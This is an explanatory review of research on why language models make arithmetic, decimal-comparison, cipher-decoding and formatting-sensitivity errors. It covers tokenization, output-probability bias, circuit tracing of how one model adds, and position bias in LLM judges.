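In 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, the answer's tokens don't line up with those of either number being added. The two numbers are split into 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, and the answer into 118|315|36. The first tokens, 830 and 352, add up to 1,183 with the carry, but the answer's first token holds only three digits, so the 3 goes at the start of the second token.

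Apart from the 0.5% of responses that were invalid or had the wrong length, every wrong answer GPT-3.5 gave to these longer sums had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong, often by a lot. Singh and Strouse take this regularity as a sign that the model followed some systematic procedure and did not just match each sum to similar ones in its training data, but they do not know what the procedure was.

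When worked examples led GPT-3.5 to rewrite the problem with commas before answering, it did nearly as well as when the problem already had commas. The version without commas contained the same information, but the model did not regroup the digits unless it wrote them out. The effect of grouping was weaker in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and stronger again in GPT-4 Turbo.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

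Several models have answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They may be comparing the digits after the point as whole numbers, and 11 is larger than 9. *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) gives one example, in which Qwen2.5-7B compared 9.11 with 9.8 and wrote, "Since 11 is greater than 8, .11 is greater than .8."

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the error of ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". On this account, the model then compares the last tokens, and 11 is larger than 9. If this were the whole cause, giving each digit its own token should remove the error, and models should make the same error with 8.12 and 8.7 as with 9.11 and 9.8.

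Other explanations attribute the error to the training text, where 9.11 often comes after 9.9. Version 9.11 of a program is newer than version 9.9, section 9.11 of a manual follows section 9.9, and 11 September is later than 9 September. A model might apply one of these orderings when comparing decimals. If the cause is version or section numbers, models should make errors with many pairs of this form, but if it is the fame of 11 September, 9.11 should be especially error-prone.

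Sandoval (2025) provides some indirect evidence in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, which tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five pairs of decimals. When the prompt labeled the question "Q:" and the answer "A:", the model said 9.11 was larger than 9.8. In a plainer layout that ended with "Answer:", it correctly picked 9.8. The tokens for the two numbers were the same in both layouts, so tokenization alone can't explain the error. The model compared 8.7 with 8.12 and 3.4 with 3.25 correctly in both layouts.

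This seems to support the 11 September explanation, but in the question-and-answer layout the model also failed to compare 10.9 with 10.11, which are both versions of Apple's Mac operating system. Five pairs are too few to choose between the explanations. The 1,000 repetitions per layout add little evidence because Sandoval ran the same prompt each time at a temperature of zero.

Sandoval also claims to have repaired the error by copying the activity of even-numbered attention heads in one layer from a correct run. Sandoval reports success on 80% of the five pairs tested, but the paper's results show only one repair. Three pairs did not need repair, and the repair failed for the pair 10.9 and 10.11.

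The problem also appears in subtraction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, VentureBeat reported that it had failed to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. In the forum thread, one user ran the equation 50 times on each of several versions. The chat version, which did not reason first, was right 4 times, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was right 47 times. Another user found that the chat version got 5.9 − 5.11 wrong but 5.90 − 5.11 right. That supports the first explanation, because with the extra zero, a model that treats the decimal digits as whole numbers compares 90 with 11 and still gets the order right.

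The United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes an informal trial in which GPT-5, in one mode of Microsoft 365, gave −0.21 as the solution of 10.9 = x + 10.11. That is exactly 1 less than the right answer, 0.79. Someone who subtracted 11 from 9 as whole numbers would get −2, and might write −0.2 or −0.02. The model may have got the hundredths right and the overall size wrong, which could happen if it worked them out separately.

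Children who are learning decimals often think that 0.11 is larger than 0.9, for the same reason that Qwen gave. Adults who can solve equations rarely make this mistake, and they would not change their answer just because a question ended in "A:" instead of "Answer:".

### Judging which number is larger

A model may represent how large a number is and still give the wrong answer about it. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Seven open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B almost always picked the second number. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model that does not reason before answering, was right 94% of the time.

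Yuchi and colleagues then trained probes on the activations of the seven smaller models. The probes identified the larger number 93.5% to 98.9% of the time. They had some advantage over the models, because they were trained on the task and the models had only one worked example. After fine-tuning on such comparisons, the models' average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, so much of the gap may have arisen because the task was unfamiliar to them. Their accuracy reached 94.8% when the fine-tuning also rewarded activations from which a probe could recover the right answer.

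The same models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. But the examples Yuchi and colleagues give are whole numbers such as 570 and 580, so this result is little evidence of how the models handle 9.11.

Sandoval cites a different view, that of Levy and Geva, who found that models represent a number by its digits and not by its value. A model could represent both, and at least one seems to use both when it adds.

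### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models, adds two-digit numbers. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

To add 36 and 59, the model follows two paths at once. On one path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the answer.

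When asked how it got 95, the model said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this method in the trace. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process. This is another reason to be careful with Qwen's explanation of why .11 is greater than .8.

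The features are also active in text that contains no arithmetic problem. The one for 6 plus 9 is active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year, 1995. The model seems to add the volume number to a year just before the journal began. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which is good evidence that the feature affects the last digit.

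This picture is simplified because Lindsey and colleagues traced a replacement model that imitates the original imperfectly. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

A model's accuracy on the same arithmetic can vary widely with how the problem is written. On 2,520 multiplications with small answers, Llama-3.2-1B got 21.0% right in symbols, 48.2% in word problems and 73.3% in Python code. These gaps suggest that the model may not use a single mechanism for all three formats.

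Naganna and colleagues looked for the cause in three Llama 3 base models. For each format, they used activation patching to list the individual neurons that most affected the answer, and kept the neurons that appeared on every format's list. Earlier research had described such neurons as a "bag of heuristics", in which, for example, one neuron responds to answers within a certain range and another to answers with a certain remainder. That description resembles the two paths in Claude.

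Switching off the shared neurons ruined the models' arithmetic quickly, while switching off the same number of random neurons did little. Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format and failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, using about 50 neurons in each of the later layers, and 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. They conclude that the formats use the same neurons and that failures come from how active those neurons are.

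The first part of this conclusion is well supported. The repair is weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the copied activations came from a successful run on the same problem. Those late-layer activations may already have contained the answer, so copying them could have supplied it without fixing any calculation. The shared neurons also don't behave identically across formats. On average, only 30.6% of them fell into exactly the same categories in all three formats, though the categories overlapped much more than chance would predict.

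### Carrying errors

A common mistake people make when adding in columns is to mishandle a carry. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 in 36 + 59 gets 85. A child who does not understand carrying may write each column's sum in full and get 815.

A model that adds as Claude 3.5 Haiku does could also answer 85 if its estimate of the sum was a little too low, such as 88, so the answer 85 doesn't show which method produced it. Such a model would be unlikely to answer 815, which is far from any reasonable estimate.

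People should do worse on sums with more carries, because each carry gives them another chance to slip. Singh and Strouse found no such trend in GPT-3.5.

Some of GPT-3.5's errors do look like lost carries, however. With digits grouped from the right, it missed 25 of the 1,300 sums, and in 24 of these it was off by one in the last digit of a token. A missing or extra carry from the group to the right would produce this error. In 23|456 + 7|891, losing the carry between the groups gives 30,347. A person could make that mistake too, but could just as easily lose the carry from the tens to the hundreds, inside a group, and get 31,247. People's errors should therefore fall in any column that receives a carry, while GPT-3.5's fell almost entirely at the boundaries between tokens. Singh and Strouse did not test people, but giving people the same 1,300 sums on paper would be a simple way to check.

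## Accuracy that depends on how probable the answer is

Tokenizers explain part of the trouble that models have with letters and digits, but the training task is another source of error. A model trained to predict text learns that some strings are much more common than others, and this affects its answers even when a fixed rule alone determines the right one.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted such errors before testing for them. Its method, borrowed from cognitive science and biology, is to ask what task shaped a system and infer from that what the system should find easy or hard. For example, a bird called Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year, so it should have a good memory for places. It does outperform the scrub jay, a relative that depends less on buried seeds, on tests of spatial memory.

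Language models are trained to predict the next token, so McCoy and colleagues expected a model's accuracy to depend on task frequency (how often the training text contains that kind of task) and output probability (how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text). They expected input probability, which is how likely the text of the question is, to have a weaker effect. A model has to choose between possible outputs when it is unsure, but it is given the input. A rare input should therefore affect accuracy only if the model needs to have seen that particular input before.

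These predictions are about which of two problems is harder for a model, not about what the model can't do, so a plain prompt without chain of thought is a fair test as long as both problems get the same prompt.

### The same rule with different sentences

The main test used shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 1 turns "How are you?" into "Ipx bsf zpv?". People in online forums commonly use a shift of 13, called rot-13, to hide spoilers.

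McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced words with unlikely ones of the same length to make the sentences less probable ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), then shuffled all the words except the first and last to make them less probable still ("Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from rot-13 and 13% of the shuffled ones. The enciphered texts were about equally improbable in both cases, so input probability doesn't explain the difference.

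An answer apparently counted as right only if every word was right, which magnifies the gap in accuracy. If errors on different words were independent, a model that got 94.5% of words right would decode about 51% of twelve-word sentences correctly, and one that got 84.4% right would decode about 13%.

The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on this and other tasks. The figures are now history, and current models may do much better.

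| What varied | Task | Probable or common | Improbable or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output probability | Decode rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Output probability | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Output probability | Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Output probability, probably | Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Output probability | Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | 67% |
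| Input probability | Encode in rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Input probability | Give a public figure's date of birth | 99% | 23% |
| Task frequency | Decode a shift of 3, or of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Task frequency | Sort words alphabetically, or in reverse | 80% | 32% |

Pig Latin moves the consonants at the start of a word to the end and adds "ay", so "rust" becomes "ustray". GPT-4 translated "etyay ithway ustray" as "yet with trust" instead of "yet with rust". The Pig Latin for "trust" is "usttray", so GPT-4's more ordinary phrase was wrong by only one letter.

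In the article task, "It does not specify time a limit" should become "It does not specify a time limit". The input and output are nearly the same, and an ordinary sentence with a few articles out of place is far more probable than a shuffled one, so the effects of input and output probability are hard to separate. McCoy and colleagues could not reliably estimate both effects in one regression, but they concluded from further experiments that output probability was probably the main cause.

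The 83% may also overstate how well GPT-4 applied the rule. A model can restore an ordinary sentence just by making it grammatical, but that shortcut fails when the right answer is ungrammatical. Given "Hal more he the props and the across distributed takes park in", GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in", moving most of the words and replacing "he" with "them".

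Rot-13 allows a neater comparison of input with output. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, shifting by 13 twice restores the original text, so encoding and decoding are the same operation. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences from gibberish but encoded only 21% of them into it. Input probability had no significant effect on GPT-4 in the reversal, Pig Latin and acronym tasks. It had a large effect on birthdays, which is unsurprising because nobody can work out a date of birth from a name.

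The ciphers are the most striking example of the effect of task frequency. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, but tutorials often use 3 because Julius Caesar did. Reverse alphabetical order is a weaker example, since people also find the alphabet harder backwards, but number sorting provides a useful control. Alphabetical order comes up in web text about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending order come up about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers correctly 82% of the time in ascending order and 80% of the time in descending order.

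### Counting to 29 and to 30

GPT-4 also counted better when the answer was a common number. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that it counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters and 17% of the time when there were 29. The original experiment used 30 lists of each length.

In an example from McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 answered "30" for a list of 30 letters and also for a list of 29. A model that tends to output "30" for any list of about that length will be right about lists of 30 and wrong about slightly shorter or longer ones. This tendency may account for both figures, so the 97% doesn't show that GPT-4 could count to 30.

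McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 counted the items in a list much more accurately when the answer was a number common in text, even when the lists with common and rare answers had the same average length. They controlled for length because small numbers are more common than large ones and short lists are easier to count. To do this, they picked numbers at least twice as common as any of the four nearest numbers and compared each with those four.

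### How a common answer can outweigh the evidence

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of output probability with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(answer), the prior, is how probable the answer is as text before seeing the question. P(question | answer), the likelihood, is how probable the question would be if that answer were correct.

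A sentence has only one encoding in rot-13, so the likelihood is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Multiplying the prior by 0 rules out every wrong answer, however common it is. But a model only approximates the likelihood, and neural networks rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero. If a wrong answer keeps some likelihood, a high enough prior can make it score higher than the right one.

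One test sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl". In rot-13, "owl" is "bjy" and "own" is "bja". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model's reading of "bjy" favours "owl" over "own" by 9 to 1, but that "own" is 20 times as probable as "owl" after "a bridge of their". Then

- "owl" scores 9 × 1 = 9
- "own" scores 1 × 20 = 20

The odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong word, "own". If these were the only candidates, "own" would have a probability of 20/29, or about 69%, and at a temperature of zero the model would write it every time. The right word would be more probable only if the letters favoured it by more than 20 to 1.

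McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and replaced one word in each with an unlikely word spelled almost the same way. GPT-4 changed "collaborate with otters" to "collaborate with others" and "a very beige responsibility" to "a very big responsibility". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 restored the ordinary sentence more often than they gave the correct one.

If a model can hardly read a cipher, the likelihood barely distinguishes one answer from another, and the prior should almost entirely determine the output. GPT-4's answers for a shift of 10 fit this well. They differed from the right answer by 68.4 single-character edits on average, compared with 3.4 for rot-13, and many were well-known sayings. When the right answer was a sentence about a university professor, GPT-4 produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

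The general frequency of the answer can't explain every error. With a shift of 2, "This decision was influenced" became "This decryption was engineered", although "decryption" is much rarer than "decision". The instructions were about decoding a cipher, which presumably made words on that subject more likely. The prior in the formula should therefore be the probability of the answer given that prompt. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's behaviour should resemble that of a system that calculates a prior and a likelihood and multiplies them, not that the model does this calculation itself.

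Models may also do better on ordinary text because they have memorized how particular words look in a cipher. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) suggests this for GPT-4o. With a shift of 3, the model decoded 100% of texts made of ordinary English words but only 28% of texts made of random nonsense words. Its training data may well have contained "wkh" for "the" often enough for the model to memorize it. The data is less likely to have contained many words in a shift of 9, yet GPT-4o still decoded 68% of the ordinary texts and 32% of the nonsense texts at that shift. (Each figure comes from only 25 texts.) The shuffled sentences in the GPT-4 experiment also consisted of real words, so memorization should have helped with those too. Memorization probably adds to the effect of output probability, but it doesn't replace it.

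### Correct letters, wrong word

A chain of thought should reduce the influence of the prior, since it puts the decoded letters in the context. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with seven-letter strings, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". Each string was two tokens long, and they enciphered it with all 25 shifts. GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts without written steps and averaged 32% with them. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the underlying arithmetic.

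Output probability still had a large effect. When GPT-4 decoded rot-13 with written steps, it got 70% of the most probable outputs right and 26% of the least probable.

Accuracy also fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12, then recovered towards 25. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute this to random errors in the individual steps. Moving each letter n places back or 26 − n places forward undoes a shift of n, so the shorter route takes min(n, 26 − n) moves per letter. If each move had a 1% chance of going wrong, a seven-letter string would come out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1 (7 moves) and 43% of the time at a shift of 12 (84 moves). GPT-4 also seems to have combined the two routes at times, moving letters forward by the number of places it should have moved them back.

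Accuracy rose sharply at a shift of 13, although it should have been lowest there under this explanation, because that shift takes the most moves. Prabhakar and colleagues attribute the rise to memorization, since rot-13 is by far the most common shift in web text. In a regression on GPT-4's answers, output probability, shift frequency and the number of moves all had significant effects, but the probability of the enciphered input did not. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar patterns.

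They also compared the letters in GPT-4's written steps with the word it finally gave. Each row of the table covers 100 strings.

| Shift | Correct word | Steps right, answer right | Steps right, answer wrong | Steps wrong, answer right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4 | Improbable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
| 13 | Probable | 15 | 1 | 55 | 29 |
| 13 | Improbable | 7 | 9 | 19 | 65 |

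The probability of the word hardly affected the accuracy of GPT-4's steps. At a shift of 4, it got all the letters right for 26 probable and 21 improbable strings, and at a shift of 13 for 16 of each. Nearly all the difference arose when it put the letters together. For instance, if its steps gave S, T, A and Z, it might write "STAY". At a shift of 4, such changes corrected 34 probable words whose letters were wrong in the steps, but introduced errors into 14 of the 21 improbable strings whose letters were all right.

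Prabhakar and colleagues write that the final answers were generally less accurate than the steps. In these figures, that is true only of the improbable strings at a shift of 4. In the other three rows, the final answers were more accurate, by a wide margin for probable words. GPT-4 made more rescues at a shift of 13, possibly because it had learned rot-13 from forums and could also decode some words directly from the ciphertext.

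The model's accuracy still depended on writing out the letters. When the prompt told GPT-4 to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, accuracy fell to about the same level as without any steps.

Later models are much better at these ciphers. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reports up to 98.4% accuracy for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. But the paper used only strings from the most probable group, so its result doesn't show whether improbable answers are still harder. A retest of o1, an earlier reasoning model, addresses that question directly.

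### Inferring a prior from a model's answers

The Bayesian account would be easier to test if researchers could measure a model's prior separately. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) do this in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* by asking questions that contain no evidence. They gave small models random strings of letters and asked which shift, from 0 to 25, had produced each one. A random string fits every shift equally well, so any consistent preference must come from the model.

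For each string i, they recorded the model's probability for every shift and took the logarithm of its ratio to the probability of one reference shift. They treat these log-ratios, yᵢ, as a sum:

yᵢ = u + δᵢ + noise

Here u is the prior, also in log-ratios, and δᵢ is the evidence in the string. For random strings, δᵢ is zero, and the best estimate of u is the average of the yᵢ, pulled slightly towards zero by an assumption built into the method. If the average log-ratio of shift 3 to the reference shift were 3, the model's prior would make shift 3 about 20 times (e³) as probable as the reference shift.

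None of the three models had an even prior over shifts. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 gave higher probability to a few shifts, mostly small ones, and the larger version gave one shift a much higher probability than the rest. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect Caesar's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread probability more widely.

These priors are over shifts, so they are more relevant to task frequency than to the probability of a decoded sentence. A preference for small shifts may also just be a preference for small numbers, which one could check by asking the model for a number from 0 to 25 without mentioning ciphers. Cheng and colleagues take the narrow margins of error as a sign that the method has identified the priors well, but averaging over many strings gives a precise average even if the model's preferences vary a lot between strings.

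They have so far used the method only on questions that give no evidence, here and in ambiguous questions about social stereotypes. A stronger test of the Bayesian account would be to measure a model's prior this way and then use it to predict which errors the model makes on real ciphers.

### When people read what they expect

People also correct improbable text towards something more likely. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi, in which people read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter". Readers often took this sentence to mean that the mother gave the candle to the daughter, although it literally means that she gave the daughter to the candle.

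Psychologists call this noisy-channel comprehension. The reader treats a sentence as a message that may have picked up errors on the way, and looks for the one the writer probably meant:

P(meant | seen) ∝ P(seen | meant) × P(meant)

The same formula applies here. People can easily leave out "to", and mothers give candles to daughters far more often than they give daughters to candles, so adding the missing word will usually be correct.

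A bias towards probable text is rational if the text may contain errors or the reader may have misread it, and if the reader's expectations suit the source. GPT-4's bias often met this standard. At a shift of 4, overriding the letters it had decoded corrected 34 answers per 100 probable words and spoiled 7, a net gain of 27. On improbable strings, it lost 13 right answers per 100. Overriding would therefore increase accuracy on any mixture in which more than about a third of the strings were probable, and most messages that people encipher are ordinary language.

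The same bias is an error when the task is to reproduce a text and the reader has good evidence of what the text is. The reader must copy a password, a serial number or a quotation with a misprint exactly. A person who has decoded S, T, A and Z and suspects a mistake can recheck the last letter before deciding between "STAZ" and "STAY".

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks. They think people would probably also write "own" for "owl", so that error may not be unique to models. But they expect people to be better than models at ignoring probability when a rule determines the answer, and at applying one rule to a new case. Someone who can undo a shift of 3 would be very unlikely to fail at a shift of 2, so GPT-4's drop from 76% to 2% is much more likely to be an error that people don't make.

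GPT-4 also gave no sign that it had guessed. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected fifteen wrong answers from its chat version on tasks that involved counting 29 letters, swapping articles in improbable text, and decoding a cipher with a shift of 10. After each wrong answer, they asked it to rate the question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time. A person who made up a sentence because they couldn't read the cipher would know that the task had been hard.

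## Answers that change with formatting and order

Large language models can change their answers when the layout of a question changes, even when a rule fixes the right answer. Llama-3.1-8B ranked 9.11 above 9.8 in one layout and below it in another. Many other models change their answers when somebody moves a line break or lists the options in a different order.

A change to a prompt preserves its meaning if the right answer stays the same and a reader still has the information needed to find it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a test of how stable models' answers are, uses this criterion. Replacing "Answer:" with "ANSWER -" meets it. Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question usually does too, except when one of them is "all of the above", which makes no sense at the top of a list. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, counted 78 questions with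 options of this kind among 1,140 from MMLU, a widely used test covering 57 subjects.

### Constant accuracy, changing answers

Researchers usually measure the effect of changes in formatting or order in one of two ways. The spread is the model's accuracy in its best format minus its accuracy in its worst. The flip rate is the share of questions that the model answers differently in different formats. If the options have been reordered, two answers count as the same when the chosen options have the same content, even if their letters differ.

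The two measures can differ widely. Suppose a model answers the same ten questions in two layouts. R stands for the right answer, and X and Y stand for different wrong answers.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1 | R | R | R | R | R | R | X | X | X | X |
| Layout 2 | R | R | R | X | X | X | R | R | R | Y |

The model gets six of ten questions right in each layout, so its accuracy is 60% in both and the spread is zero. But its answers to questions 4 to 10 differ between the layouts, so the flip rate is 70%. Question 10 counts as a flip because the model gives a different wrong answer in each layout.

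For a given set of layouts, the spread in accuracy can't exceed the flip rate, because accuracy changes only if answers do. The flip rate tends to rise with the number of layouts, since a single deviating answer counts as a flip, so a flip rate from two layouts is not comparable with one from four. The flip rate also includes any answers that would have changed if the model had received the same prompt twice.

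### Separators, spaces and capitals

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar that generates equivalent formats for a prompt. It changes the separators, the spacing, the numbering of options and the capitalization of labels such as "Passage:", but not the words. For each of 53 tasks, they drew ten formats at random and put one or five worked examples in the prompt. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76.

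Part of the typical gap between a model's best and worst scores across ten formats may be chance, because some scores will be higher than others even if no format has a consistent effect. With 1,000 questions, 50% accuracy and unrelated answers in each format, chance would produce an average gap of about 5 points, so it can't explain a gap of 76 points. Sclar and colleagues also found that a format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so the choice of format can change which model scores higher.

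Later models have the same weakness. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. In *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), writing numbers in a different format changed 63.1% of Mistral-7B's answers, while another kind of rewording changed 27.3%.

Romanou and colleagues tested stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most harmful change of each kind.

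| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, missing, split or merged words, extra spaces | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrases | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typos and missing words also make a text harder for people to read, so the top row is weak evidence of an error that human readers don't make. Quotation marks and line breaks around a question would hardly bother a human reader. They lowered the share of questions the small model answered correctly by more than 20 percentage points but had little effect on the two commercial models.

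Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and layout of the prompt, and how much from some questions being harder than others. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

In the ten-question example, the total variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The model gets questions 4 to 9 right half the time, so each has a variance of 0.25, and the other four have none. The average variance within a question is therefore 0.15, and layout accounts for 0.15 / 0.24, or 62.5%, of the total. Changes to the prompt accounted for more than 25% of the variance in the two commercial models and about half in most of the open-weight ones. The problem is smaller than these figures suggest, because a model that gets nearly everything right has little variance, and a few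 changed answers can make up a large share of it. The figures may also include some random variation, because Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once.

### The order of the options

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) used the correct answers to look for the best and worst order of options for each question. GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 84.2% to 97.3% on a test of logical deduction and from 27% to 80% on abstract algebra. Because the order was chosen separately for each question, no single way of ordering the options would produce these scores. The gap between the lowest and highest scores instead gives the share of questions that GPT-4 got right in some orders and wrong in others.

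In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answer to the same position in every MMLU question. Llama-30B's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the right answers were all at A, and fell to 41.2% when they were all at D. GPT-3.5 did best with them at C (74.2%) and worst with them at D (60.9%).

Hanna and Feng tested more recent models on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They asked each question once for each rotation of its options (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC).

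| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC accuracy | ARC flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 94.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 95.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 89.4% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 77.2% | 30.0% |

They also calculated each model's accuracy with the right answer at A, B, C and D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on MMLU, it was 0.42 points. The model was almost equally accurate wherever the right answer was, yet it changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions. Moving all the right answers to A, as Zheng and colleagues did, would have revealed almost nothing about these changes.

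The order of options affects answers more when there are more options. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) tested five models fine-tuned to choose between options. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, shuffling the options changed 31.4% to 54.9% of their answers. All five gave the same answer when the same request was repeated, so these changes were not random variation. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) also found that the effect grows with the number of options, and that it builds up when a model makes several decisions in a row.

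### The order of the premises

The order of premises can also affect a model's reasoning. For *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) wrote logic problems from facts about a person called Alice and rules with invented words, such as "If fum, then wozz." A model had to prove a conclusion step by step. With twelve rules listed in the order in which the proof uses them, GPT-4-turbo gave a valid proof for 96.5% of the problems. With the rules in four other orders, it scored between 76.0% and 84.5%. PaLM 2-L's score fell from 88.0% to 57.5% when the order of the rules was reversed.

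The most common error was inventing a fact. Chen and colleagues explain that the models tended to apply the rules in the order listed, so when the next rule did not apply yet, a model might make up the fact that rule required.

"Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models" reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. This drop exaggerates the effect of reordering, because the paper searched for orders that made a model fail. Some of the new versions would probably confuse people too. In one, Thomas withdraws 50 twenty-dollar bills, spends half of what he has left when he gets home, triples his money and changes it into five-dollar bills. The problem mentions only afterwards that he lost 10 bills on the way home. The right answer is 240 five-dollar bills, but a model subtracted the lost bills at the end and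 answered 290.

People also find premises easier to use when they follow the order of the proof, though Chen and colleagues cite research in which order did not drastically affect human performance. They did not test people on the problems they gave the models. Someone with a pencil could look for the next applicable rule wherever it appeared, but searching through twelve rules made of invented words would take time and might lead to some mistakes.

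### Judges that favour a position

Developers often use one language model to judge which of two texts is better. If the judge sees each pair in both orders, every text comes first once, so an unbiased judge should choose the first text half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured how far 21 judges were from half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which means that Qwen chose one of the positions 69.2% of the time.

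A judge can have a bias score near zero and still be inconsistent. If it always chose the first text for half of the pairs and always the second for the other half, it would score zero, although swapping the texts would reverse every verdict. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal the problem either. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were among the most biased judges, but they almost always repeated their verdicts when the order stayed the same.

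Language models that compare two texts often change their verdict when the order of the texts is swapped. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares answers that contain advertising, eight judges gave inconsistent verdicts after a swap 31.4% of the time on average, and the best of them did so 24.4% of the time. Judges could also declare a tie, so some of these changes were only between a tie and a preference. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports rates from 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

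A judge's position bias also depends on what it is judging. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 order-dependent verdicts when comparing summaries. It chose the second text both times in 794 of them and the first text both times in only one. On the material that Norman and colleagues used, the same model's bias was only 0.041. A review, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), notes that the bias is strongest when the two texts are close in quality.

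### Why order affects the answer

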